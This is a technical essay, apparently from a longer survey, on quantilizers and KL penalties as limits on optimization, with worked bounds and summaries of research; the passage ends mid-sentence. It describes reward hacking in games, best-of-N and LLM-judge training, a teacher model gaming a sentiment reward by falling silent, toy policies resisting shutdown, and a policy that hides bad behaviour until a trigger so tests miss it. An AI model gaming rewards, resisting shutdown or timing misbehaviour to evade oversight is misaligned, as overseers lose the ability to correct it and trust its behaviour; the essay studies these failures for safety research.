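Under a quantilizer, no event can be more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy. This holds even if the cut-off falls in the middle of an action, so that the quantilizer keeps only part of that action's probability. If q = 0.01 and the base policy causes some disaster with probability one in a million, the quantilizer causes it with probability at most one in ten thousand. The expected value of any harm that is never negative is also at most 1/q times its value under the base policy. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times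 that from its base policy, and from a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

This works even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to picking from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. If you always take the best-looking apple, you may get the rotten one every time. If the heap has 1,000 apples and you pick at random from the ten that look best, you get the rotten one at most 10% of the time, however good it looks.

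Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee has a higher expected utility. If a strategy made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does, the guarantee would fail if that action were the only harmful one. So each action's probability can be at most 1/q times its probability under the base policy. Expected utility is highest when the strategy gives the top-ranked action its maximum probability, then the next, and so on until the probabilities sum to one.

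Simpler ways of limiting optimization can fail because a system that only has to do well enough might build a maximizer to do the task. If people almost never do that, a quantilizer based on their behaviour will rarely do it either.

### Swapping a quantilizer's objective

A quantilizer is objective-stable only if q is large. In the charity example, if someone swaps the utilities of deceiving donors and holding a bake sale, the 0.1-quantilizer now holds a bake sale every time, so the two objectives lead to policies with no plan in common. This can happen whenever q is 1/2 or less. When q is 0.8, the sets of actions kept under any two objectives must overlap, and each quantilizer picks an action from the overlap at least three quarters of the time.

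The ceiling on each event's probability doesn't change with the objective, and this can be enough to stop a quantilizer from being retargeted towards outcomes we want to avoid. Suppose the base policy resists shutdown once in 1,000 times and otherwise accepts it. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer resists at most one time in ten, whatever its objective, so no permutation can make it favour resistance over acceptance. In general, if B is the set of outcomes to avoid and A contains all the others, the quantilizer favours A under every objective as long as the base policy's probability of B is below q/2. It can still switch between ordinary tasks when its objective changes, like the household robot that could learn any of fifty chores.

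This argument fails if the base is uniform over plans or outcomes. Most of what the base policy does then requires staying active, so the ceiling on staying active is useless, and the power-seeking theorem applies to the quantilizer. The following table shows Pac-Man's chance of survival with two different bases. Each row covers two of the six orderings of the utilities.

| Rank of death in the objective | Uniform base over the three outcomes, q = 1/3 | Base with 98% death and 1% for each fruit, q = 0.1 |
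|---|---|---|
| Best | 0% | 0% |
| Middle | 100% | 10% |
| Worst | 100% | 20% |

If death represents accepting shutdown, the second quantilizer accepts shutdown most of the time, even under objectives that rank it last, and almost all of this safety comes from the base distribution.

The ceiling applies to brilliant plans as well as disastrous ones. If the base policy has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a cure for a disease, the 0.01-quantilizer has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance.

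### Retries and repeated decisions

People who want a cure won't stop after one attempt. Turner points out that operators would probably rerun a quantilizer until it did something interesting. The base policy's behaviour therefore has to be safe *given that it does something interesting*.

Suppose that a million runs of the base policy produce nine safe cures, one cure that involves seizing a laboratory, and nothing else of use. The 0.01-quantilizer ranks both kinds of cure above everything else, so it finds a cure about once in 1,000 runs and seizes a laboratory about once in 10,000. The risk in any single run is low, but operators who keep running it until they have a cure will have a 10% chance of ending up with a seized laboratory. A smaller q would produce a cure in fewer runs without changing that 10%. If most ways of doing something impressive require power, as the theorem suggests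 they might, the probability could be far higher.

The guarantee also weakens when a system makes many decisions and quantilizes each one separately, because the limits on how much each decision can raise a disaster's probability multiply. If a disaster takes three decisions and has a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution, then with q = 0.01 the combined limit is a factor of 100³, or a million, and the disaster could happen every time without violating the guarantee.

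An extreme example is a program that buys or sells one share every minute. The base policy makes both choices equally often, so a quantilizer with q = 0.5 can at most double the probability of either, which is enough to make it certain. Suppose another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the file as software. By choosing each trade, the system could write any program of that length, even though each trade on its own is ordinary.

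Quantilizing whole sequences keeps the original ceiling of 1/q on how much more likely a harmful outcome can become, but it lowers performance. Suppose the system plays two games, and in each it names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that many points. A base policy that picks both numbers at random averages 1 point in total. If the system quantilizes each game separately with q = 1/8, it averages 1.875 points, but a harmful pair of numbers can become 64 times as likely. If it quantilizes the pair instead, it averages about 1.67 points, and a harmful pair can become only 8 times as likely. Quantilizing whole sequences also takes a lot of computation. The obvious method for q = 0.01 is to draw hundreds of complete plans from the base policy, evaluate them all and choose at random among the best 1%.

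### Carey's tests in three games

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee helps if the objective leaves something out. In this model, the true value of an action is its stated reward plus a hidden reward that the designer forgot to write down. People's demonstrations supply the missing information, because their hidden reward is no worse than −k on average. If no action has a hidden reward above c, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least

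$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{stated reward}] \;-\; \frac{k}{q} \;-\; \frac{1-q}{q}\,c.$$

The last term covers demonstrators whose large successes offset large failures. Suppose half of their actions have a hidden reward of +100 and half have −100, so that k is zero. If the stated reward ranks the bad half higher, a 0.5-quantilizer keeps only that half and loses 100, exactly as the formula allows. If hidden rewards have no upper limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee, but pure imitation still does because it keeps the successes along with the failures.

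Carey then tested quantilizers in three simulated games with flawed rewards. In the first, a car had to get out of a valley but earned reward for being far to the right. In the second, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forwards but earned reward for leaning forwards. The third was a pinball game in which players could use an unwanted trick to score indefinitely, by trapping the ball between two bumpers. For each game, Carey trained networks to imitate only the human runs that scored best on the flawed reward, and compared them with networks that imitated all the runs and with ordinary reinforcement learning.

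Reinforcement learning optimised the flawed rewards and performed badly by the true standard in all three games. The quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning in all three, but only the q = 0.01 quantilizer in the hopping-robot game clearly beat plain imitation. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Pinball was the only game where the theory offered a useful guarantee, because the trick could only lower the true score. These results support quantilizing as a defence against a bad objective, but they are much weaker evidence that it adds capability to imitation, which is the reason for using an objective at all.

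### Selecting among a model's samples

Language models already have a base policy, and it is easy to apply best-of-N sampling to them, which is a close relative of quantilization. The model generates N responses, a scoring model rates them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. An event can occur in the chosen response only if it occurs in at least one of the N, so it is at most N times as likely as in a single response sampled from the model. Best-of-100 therefore has the same upper bound as a 0.01-quantilizer, a factor of 100, but it puts more weight on the very highest-scoring responses.

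This ceiling does not prevent reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a common pattern in which stronger selection first improves the true quality of responses and then, past a threshold, makes it worse. Its proposed remedy is to hedge by giving up some of the score to stay closer to the base model.

A test on models that control robots shows that the useful range of selection strengths can be narrow. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the base policy completed its tasks safely 43.8% of the time. Choosing among 75 candidate actions, with the probability spread over several high scorers, raised this by 8 or 9 percentage points. Spreading the probability much more evenly kept the choices closer to the base policy, but most of the gain disappeared.

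Another approach is to repair the score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) traces the problem to scoring models that are accurate only on typical responses, and proposes lowering a response's score when the scoring model is uncertain about it. This would allow stronger selection, but it relies on the system recognizing unfamiliar responses.

All of these methods need someone to choose the ceiling. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) sets it from data. The method takes a newly optimized policy, caps the probability of each action at a multiple of its probability under a policy known to be safe, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The user sets a limit on risk. The algorithm then raises the multiple step by step and stops before the risk estimated from the safe policy's record exceeds that limit.

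Prinster and colleagues tried this with a 14-million-parameter language model that proposed sequences in a synthetic version of protein design. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules of the task. With a moderate cap, the model broke the rules less often and found slightly better sequences, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. So limiting how far training can move a policy need not reduce performance, at least when the behaviour it prevents is useless as well as forbidden.

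Broken rules were common enough in this experiment to show up in the data, but rare disasters are harder to rule out. To certify a risk of one in ten thousand, the method needs roughly ten thousand observations, even when the safe policy's record contains no disasters. With fewer, it falls back on the safe policy. The quantilizer's guarantee has the same gap, because it is a multiple of a base probability that somebody has to know. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions should come from. Human records are only a partial answer, because few people have ever been in the position of an AI system that could prevent its own shutdown.

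## How far a KL penalty limits the effect of changing the objective

Language model developers who anchor training to a base policy mostly use a KL penalty instead of a quantilizer's cut-off. The optimal policy under this penalty has an exact formula, which implies a limit on how much any objective can raise the odds of an outcome. The limit depends on the size of the rewards, the weight of the penalty and the base policy.

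### The best policy under the penalty

Let π₀ be the base policy, r(x) the reward for response x, and β the weight of the penalty. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The maximum is at

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Each response keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

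Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Substituting the definition of π* into J and rearranging gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise. So π* is the only best policy.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the formula is Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior, the factor exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the trained policy as the posterior. Suppose the base policy makes one response three times as likely as another, and the second response's reward is higher by 1. With β = 1, the evidence favors the second response by a factor of e, or about 2.7, so the odds go from 3 to 1 to about 3 to 2.7. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian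 Lens* (2026) applies the same interpretation to human ratings and automatic checks, which differ only in where the reward comes from.

Korbak and colleagues use this to explain why the penalty keeps a model fluent and varied. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the single highest-rewarded response, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

### A ceiling on the odds

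He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a method for training image generators, write the formula as a ratio. The odds between two outputs after training are the odds before training, multiplied by the exponential of their reward difference over β. If all rewards lie within a range R, that difference is at most R. Adding up over all the responses in two sets A and B gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi^*(A)} \;\le\; e^{R/\beta}\,\frac{\pi_0(B)}{\pi_0(A)}.$$

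An objective reaches this ceiling if it gives the top reward to everything in B and the bottom reward to everything in A. The opposite objective lowers the odds of B by the same factor. Here are the two extremes when the base policy chooses A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time, and R = 1:

| β | Largest factor on the odds | Highest probability of B | Lowest probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.37% |
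| 0.25 | 55 | 35.5% | 0.02% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 0.007% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | Odds of 4.9 million to one | About 2 in 100 billion |

B can overtake A only if β is below R/ln 99, or about 0.218. Above that value, training is non-retargetable from A to B.

As with the quantilizer, training can still switch the policy between ordinary tasks. Suppose the base policy does two tasks equally often and β is 0.25. If the first task earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, the trained policy does the first 98% of the time. Swapping the rewards lowers that to 2%. But if the base policy does something once in a million times, no objective with rewards between 0 and 1 can raise that above about once in 18,000.

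The protection again depends on the base policy, and a base that is uniform over outcomes gives the Boltzmann chooser from the Pac-Man example. Making B rarer in the base has a limited effect because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the odds. Reducing B's base probability from one in a hundred to one in a million lowers the threshold from 0.218 to 0.072, so making B 10,000 times rarer lets the designer weaken the penalty only by a factor of three.

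The ceiling depends on R/β, so β alone doesn't determine it. Some algorithms also rescale the reward. He et al. build on one called GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group of responses to the same prompt. If one response in 100 earns 1 and the others earn 0, the scaled rewards differ by about 10. If half of them earn 1, the difference is only 2. The pressure on the odds is therefore greater when success is rare. If a scoring model's rewards have no upper limit, there is no ceiling, which matters when the model occasionally makes enormous errors.

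### The same ceiling on useful changes

Now let B be the set of correct answers to a hard mathematics problem that the base policy solves 1% of the time. The numbers in the table stay the same. At β = 1, rewarding correct answers can't raise the success rate above 2.7%.

Dymetman gives the β needed for a target success rate μ when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the base policy succeeds with probability p:

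$$\beta = \frac{1}{\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \ln\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

Reaching a 90% success rate requires a β of 0.45 if the base policy succeeds half the time, 0.23 if it succeeds 10% of the time, and about 0.15 if it succeeds 1% of the time. With a β of about 0.15, training can multiply the odds of success by 891, and it can do the same to the odds of harmful behaviour if the reward favours it. Harmful behaviour that occurs 1% of the time in the base policy could then also reach 90%, but behaviour that occurs once in a million times could reach only 0.09%. A penalty that allows a skill to develop therefore protects only against behaviour that is much rarer in the base policy than the skill.

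*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes this tension between preventing reward hacking and allowing improvement. In one of its simulated worlds, an agent is supposed to push a box upwards, but a tile at the bottom pays a spurious bonus of 5, and collecting it repeatedly means pushing the box down. In a variant, the agent can collect the bonus and still move the box up. An agent that has learned to visit the tile has departed from its earlier behaviour in both worlds, so one can't tell from the size of the departure whether it did any harm.

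Opryshko and colleagues replace the distance limit with a method that predicts what the agent would learn with and without a surprising new experience. It scores both resulting policies by the agent's current estimate of value and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In seven simulated tasks, this did about as well as training on the true reward. The method needs a starting set of experiences without the exploit, so it relies on trusted data much as a KL penalty relies on a trusted base policy.

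The limit on change also applies to safety training. If the base policy resists shutdown 1% of the time, at β = 1 the strongest punishment within the reward range reduces the rate only to 0.37%. No penalized objective can reduce it to zero, because the formula multiplies the base probability by a positive number.

Developers can get around the ceiling by updating the reference model during training. He and colleagues object that if two images earn equal reward but one is much rarer under the base model, it stays much rarer after training. Their method periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained. In the example with β = 1, each replacement allows another factor of e. If training reaches the best policy each time, five rounds can raise B from 1% to 60%. Their method also penalizes only the roughly 10% of samples whose reward looks least reliable,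 so the ceiling doesn't apply to the rest.

### Tasks with many rewards

In a task with many steps, the first action affects later rewards as well as its own. *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) gives the formula for this case, which replaces the single reward in the exponent with the value of everything that follows the action. If each of T steps can earn up to R, these values can differ by up to TR, and the ceiling on an action's odds becomes exp(TR/β).

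The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of rewards, T, grows. With β = 1, R = 1 and a base probability of 1%, the ceiling on B is 2.7% for one reward, 60% for five, and 99.6% for ten. To keep the one-reward ceiling, the designer has to raise β in proportion to T.

A long answer that earns one reward at the end, for example by passing a test, doesn't have this problem, because the total reward lies between 0 and 1 however many words the model writes. The guarantee weakens when rewards add up, as they would for an agent that earned money or completed tasks over many days.

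Small changes in a policy's actions can have large consequences, so a KL penalty on actions may not keep outcomes close to those of the base policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports that in a simulation of glucose monitoring, policies with similar action probabilities led to vastly different glucose levels in patients. It proposes penalizing changes in how often the agent reaches each state instead of changes in its actions.

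### The cost of making something certain

If a policy does something with probability p, making it do so every time requires a KL divergence of at least ln(1/p) nats from the original policy. Dymetman derives this bound for correct answers, but it holds for any other event. The minimum is 4.6 nats for an event with a base probability of 1%, 13.8 for one in a million, and 20.7 for one in a billion. Each tenfold drop in base probability adds only 2.3 nats.

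Small changes throughout a long answer can easily add up to as large a penalty. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) uses the fact that the penalty is a sum over positions in the text, so the penalty for a strategy that departs from the base model at a fixed share of positions grows in proportion to the length. The paper counts this as protection, because a model that degraded its reasoning from beginning to end would incur a large penalty.

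The same sum makes it hard to set a KL budget, a cap on the total divergence. Suppose a useful change affects 1,000 word choices, raising the probability of the better word from 50% to 60% in each. Each choice adds 0.020 nats, so the whole improvement comes to about 20. With the same 20 nats, a policy could instead leave these choices unchanged and always do something that the base policy does about once in 485 million times. A budget large enough for many modest improvements can therefore also allow one drastic change.

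With a KL penalty instead of a KL budget, making an event certain is worthwhile only if the reward gained exceeds the penalty. At β = 0.05, the penalty for making a one-in-a-billion event certain is about 1.04, slightly more than the reward it could add if R = 1. At β = 0.04, the penalty falls to 0.83, so making the event certain becomes worthwhile.

### When training misses the best policy

The exp(R/β) ceiling describes the exact best policy, which a real network may be unable to represent. Dymetman shows how far a trained model can be from this policy, using a model that writes three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last digits match, so nine of the 27 sequences are correct. Each digit the model writes can depend only on the one before it, so the model can't reliably match the last digit to the first while varying the second. At β = 0.1, the exact policy would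 spread most of its probability over all nine correct sequences, but the trained model put 97% on 0, 0, 0.

A weaker limit survives imperfect training. The base policy pays no penalty, so a trained policy that scores at least as well on the penalized objective must have gained enough reward to cover its own penalty. It can gain at most R, and therefore

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \le \frac{R}{\beta}.$$

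With β = 1 and R = 1, this allows a divergence of one nat, which is enough to raise B from 1% to about 36%. The optimal policy would raise it to only 2.7%, so a designer who relies on that figure is assuming that training comes close to the optimum.

### Jumps at ties

A KL penalty also affects how abruptly a policy responds to small changes in the reward. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies how the best policy depends on the reward. Without a penalty, the values of actions change gradually, by at most δ/(1 − γ) if no reward changes by more than δ, where each later step counts γ times as much as the one before.

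Without a KL penalty, a tiny change in the objective can cause a large change in the optimal policy. Suppose ten actions are equally good and the policy chooses each 10% of the time. An arbitrarily small bonus for one makes it the only best action, and its probability goes to 100%. Ties like this are common in language, where many phrasings or lines of reasoning may get the same reward. This sensitivity can be useful. For example, a tiny length penalty makes the shortest correct answers the only best ones.

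Xu proves that an entropy bonus removes these jumps. If the bonus has weight α, the probability of any set of actions in a given state changes by at most

$$\frac{\delta}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}.$$

The result also applies to KL penalties because of an identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025). A KL penalty of weight β is the same as an entropy bonus of weight β plus an extra reward of β ln π₀(x) for each response x. Changing the objective doesn't affect this extra reward, so the limit still holds with β in place of α, as long as the base policy π₀ gives every action some probability.

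For a single decision with a KL penalty weight of β = 1, changing every reward by at most 0.1 can move a probability by no more than 5 percentage points. With β = 0.05, the limit rises to 100 points and so rules nothing out. Long horizons loosen the limit too, and a discount factor of γ = 0.99 makes it 100 times larger. Xu also notes that smoothing has a drawback, because the policy keeps giving some probability to actions with lower estimated value.

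A policy that responds smoothly to small changes in the objective isn't necessarily objective-stable, because swapping objectives is usually a large change. If the base policy gives two responses equally often and β = 1, swapping rewards of 1 and 0 lowers the first response's probability from 73% to 27%. In the example with base probabilities of 99% and 1%, the same swap lowers B's probability only from 2.7% to 0.37%. The penalty is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the base policy.

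### Guaranteed reward is different from stable behaviour

Some theoretical papers describe penalized policies as robust to changes in the reward. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove that the best policy under a penalty is also optimal, without the penalty, for a worst-case reward, which is the one an adversary would choose to make the agent do badly if the adversary were itself penalized for departing from the original reward.

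Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out which changes a policy can withstand. For a single decision with a KL penalty, suppose someone subtracts Δ(x) from the reward for each response, where a negative Δ(x) is an increase. If

$$\sum_x \pi_0(x)\,e^{\Delta(x)/\beta} \le 1,$$

then the policy still earns on average at least J(π), its original reward minus its penalty. The condition allows big cuts only to responses that are rare under the base policy, and any cut requires increases elsewhere.

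In the example with β = 0.25, B earns 1, A earns 0, and the trained policy chooses B 35.5% of the time. Its average reward is 0.355 and its penalty is 0.248, so the guarantee is 0.107. The worst-case reward gives 0.107 to both A and B. Every policy is optimal for that reward, so we learn little from the fact that the trained policy is too.

If the developers swap the two rewards, so that A earns 1 and B earns 0, the sum in the condition is 0.99 × e⁻⁴ + 0.01 × e⁴, or about 0.56, so the guarantee covers this swap. The already trained policy earns 0.645 under the new reward, far more than the guaranteed 0.107. But if the developers retrain from the same base with the swapped reward, the probability of B falls from 35.5% to 0.02%.

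The guarantee concerns how well a fixed policy performs under a different reward. It is useful if developers deploy a policy trained on a somewhat wrong reward. It doesn't limit how much the policy changes when they rerun the training procedure with another objective.

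## How a policy can stay close to its base and still behave badly

Quantilizers and KL penalties can keep bad behaviour rare only if it is rare in the base policy. But the base policy is usually a model that learned to predict what people do, and it may give some probability to things those people would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that even an ideal predictor has this flaw, and that reinforcement learning can amplify it.

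### Close to the imitator, far from the people

Suppose a group of trusted people never resist shutdown, and a model trained to imitate them resists 1% of the time. Imitation training minimizes the KL divergence of the people from the model, which here is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, so the model is an excellent imitator by that measure. The divergence in the other direction, of the model from the people, is infinite because the model sometimes does something they never do.

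A KL penalty compares the trained policy with the base model rather than with the people the model imitates. If the model's divergence from those people is infinite, a policy that copies the model exactly has the same infinite divergence but incurs no penalty. Cohen and colleagues point out that KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so the policy and the people can both be close to the model while the policy is infinitely far from the people.

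### What an ideal imitator can't rule out

To examine whether a better imitator would solve the problem, Cohen and colleagues analyse the most careful one available in theory. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how the people choose their actions. A program that is n bits long starts with a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. The imitator then raises the weight of programs that predicted the people's past actions well, and takes a weighted average of all the programs' predictions. This scheme is called Solomonoff induction, and no computer can run it exactly.

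We can modify any program that describes the people so that it behaves as before until some event E happens, and from then on pursues objective U as well as possible. If E has never happened, the original and modified programs have made identical predictions, so no evidence so far favours either. If the modification takes Δ extra bits, the modified program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Since this is true for every program on the list, the imitator gives a total probability of at least 2^(−Δ) that the people will now start pursuing U.

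Call the imitator's distribution over future actions ξ, and let π be the policy that pursues U. Then

$$\xi(a) \ge 2^{-\Delta}\,\pi(a) \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) \le \Delta \ln 2.$$

The first theorem in the paper generalizes this. For any objective, any event that has never occurred before, and any target score below the best achievable one, there is a policy that, when the event occurs, beats the target and stays close to the imitator from then on. Its total divergence from the imitator is at most the number of bits needed to describe the objective, the event and a number that encodes the target, plus a small constant.

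If all this comes to 30 bits, the limit is 20.8 nats, however long the policy runs. The 1,000 slightly better word choices in the earlier example added up to about the same number of nats.

The policy can also delay its bad behavior until E happens. Before then, it can imitate the base perfectly and use none of its budget, so tests would find nothing unusual.

The theorem holds for any objective, so replacing U with another that is as easy to describe leaves the limit unchanged, but it may completely change what the policy does after E. A KL budget of this size therefore doesn't make training objective-stable in new situations, even if it does in familiar ones.

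Two further assumptions make the result alarming. One is that a nearly maximal score is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that could secure the highest reward forever only by taking control of its reward away from people. The other is that the description is short. "Add up the rewards" takes very few bits, but the number that encodes the target could take many, because it is the target multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to the entire history so far. Cohen and colleagues reply that one can adjust the target to make the product simple, perhaps by giving up some reward.

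### Why more demonstrations barely help

The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in the limit. More demonstrations help only because simple events are no longer unprecedented once they have occurred, so the next unprecedented event takes more bits to describe. That number of bits grows extremely slowly.

The event can be as trivial as a clock reaching a certain step. After a billion steps, the next power of two is 2³⁰, and writing the exponent 30 takes about five bits. After a billion billion steps, it is 2⁶⁰, and the exponent takes about six. Squaring the number of steps therefore adds roughly one bit, or 0.7 nats, to the budget a designer could safely allow. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

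They see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions that are missing from enormous datasets. But a real neural network may not give much probability to people changing their habits at step 2³⁰. The theorem describes what happens as predictors give weight to a wider range of possibilities, and only experiments can show how far today's networks have moved in that direction.

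Some other measures of distance are worse than KL divergence, which at least ensures that anything impossible under the base stays impossible. Total variation distance measures only how much probability has moved, so raising the probability of an ordinary action from 50% to 55% uses as much of the limit as raising that of an action people never take from zero to 5%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under a limit on total variation distance, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that maximize the reward, even if the base is a perfect copy of the trusted people.

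### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in Mixtral-8x7B, a language model then close to the state of the art in prediction. The model wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and reinforcement learning changed only the teacher. A small classifier rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the teacher's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

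The researchers had trouble with an ordinary KL penalty. Once the teacher found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the teacher from learning at all. So they built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, and trained it with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier rated each empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Because rewards add up over the conversation, a long run of empty replies gives a high total. The teacher also dropped the blank lines between turns to fit in more of them.

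Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After that, the transcript already looked like one in which nobody speaks, so the base model also predicted more silence, and staying silent added almost no divergence. A limit of 10 nats was too low for the teacher to switch fully to silence, but it used nearly all of the 10 nats to move in that direction.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared transcripts in pairs. It preferred the base model to the 20-nat policy by 88.7% to 11.3%, and to the 10-nat policy by 84.7% to 15.3%.

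Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversation without changing the budget, which halved the average divergence per token. Even so, the teacher's share of empty turns rose under the 20-nat budget and stayed about the same under the 10-nat budget. Developers who monitor the average per token can therefore miss a change that the total would show.

A KL budget of 10 nats is enough for a trained policy to always do something that the base model does in only one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one out of 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the trained policy is further from real human conversation than from the base model.

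This is an early result from one toy task and a handful of training runs, and a silent teacher isn't dangerous. But it supports the claim that reinforcement learning can move an imitator only slightly from its base policy and still push it into a simple pattern that people rarely show. It doesn't test whether policies with nearly maximal reward are generally simple, because silence would be simple whether or not it earned the most reward.

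### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose anchoring training to a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every hypothesis about the people it imitates that is still reasonably plausible compared with the leading ones, and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it.

Suppose two equally plausible hypotheses remain. One is that the people being imitated always accept shutdown, and the other is that they accept it 90% of the time and resist it 10% of the time. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the two and resists 5% of the time. The pessimistic imitator accepts 90% of the time, never resists, and asks a person for help the other 10% of the time.

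If the base policy gives an action zero probability, a policy trained under a finite KL budget must also give it zero probability. When the true description of the people being imitated is among the plausible hypotheses, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than those people do, so a KL budget measured against the imitator is at least as strict as one measured against the people themselves. If the people never resist shutdown, training under such a budget therefore cannot retarget the policy from accepting shutdown to resisting it.

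The imitator also asks for help less and less often. The sum of its cubed probabilities of asking is finite over an infinite lifetime, so the probability can exceed 10% only finitely many times.

The method is hard to build. The exact version has to weigh every possible program, which no computer can do. Language models learn to predict well on average, so they produce a single blended distribution, with no list of rival hypotheses from which to take the lowest value. Training several models and taking the minimum across them might be a start. But Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. In 2024 they had no experiments with the method, and no state-of-the-art language model used it.

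*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes lowering a response's score when the scoring model is uncertain. This applies similar caution to the reward and leaves the base policy's probabilities unchanged.

Even a working version of the method would need people available to help, and it might leave an agent with no permitted action in a completely new situation. Cohen and colleagues expect the method to allow "decently-superhuman performance" at most, because it blocks brilliant inhuman strategies as well as terrible ones.

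### Rare, enormous scoring errors

A perfect base policy would not solve every problem, because the reward can also have errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that the effect of a KL penalty depends on how often the reward is enormously wrong. They call errors heavy-tailed if their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows.

Suppose a scoring model overrates a response by more than t with probability 1/t³. A policy can copy the base model most of the time and occasionally choose a response that the scoring model greatly overrates. The table shows what the policy gains on average. For comparison, the last column shows the gain if the probability were e⁻ᵗ instead.

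| Share of responses chosen from the tail | Probability of that tail under the base | KL divergence in nats | Reward gained, heavy-tailed errors | Reward gained, exponential errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10⁶ | 0.082 | 1.5 | 0.14 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 0.020 | 15 | 0.028 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.0031 | 150 | 0.0041 |

With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward while its divergence from the base gets arbitrarily close to zero. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty fails in this case because its normalizing constant Z is infinite for every penalty weight β.

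If the scoring model's errors have nothing to do with true quality, the overrated responses are no better than average, so the policy ends up no more useful than its base despite its enormous reward. This mostly wastes the training, but it becomes dangerous if the overrated responses are also harmful. With light-tailed errors, by contrast, Kwa and colleagues find that loosening the penalty lets the best policy become as useful as one likes.

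They also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. The result is therefore a warning about other kinds of reward. A test that a program either passes or fails can't have a heavy tail, but an objective such as money earned could.

### Limiting the size of a change

Bounded rewards have their own problems. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to score responses from 0 to 9, using scores from the much larger gpt-oss-120b as the standard. They then used these judges' scores as the reward for training three other models.

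When the judges gave scores without reasoning first, most of the trained models eventually received the highest possible score from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed the decline. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it either.

The exp(R/β) ceiling from the previous section makes this less surprising. With scores from 0 to 9, even a penalty weight of 1 would allow training to multiply the odds of a response by e⁹, or about 8,100, if the rewards were not rescaled. A much heavier penalty would also have limited learning.

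Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a more general reason why a penalty can fail. They consider a checker that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Both earn a reward of 1. Suppose that training starts from the base policy, which gives acceptable answers with probability p₀, and that it follows the exact gradient of the penalized reward. Then the probability of a hack, p_H, can move from its starting value by at most

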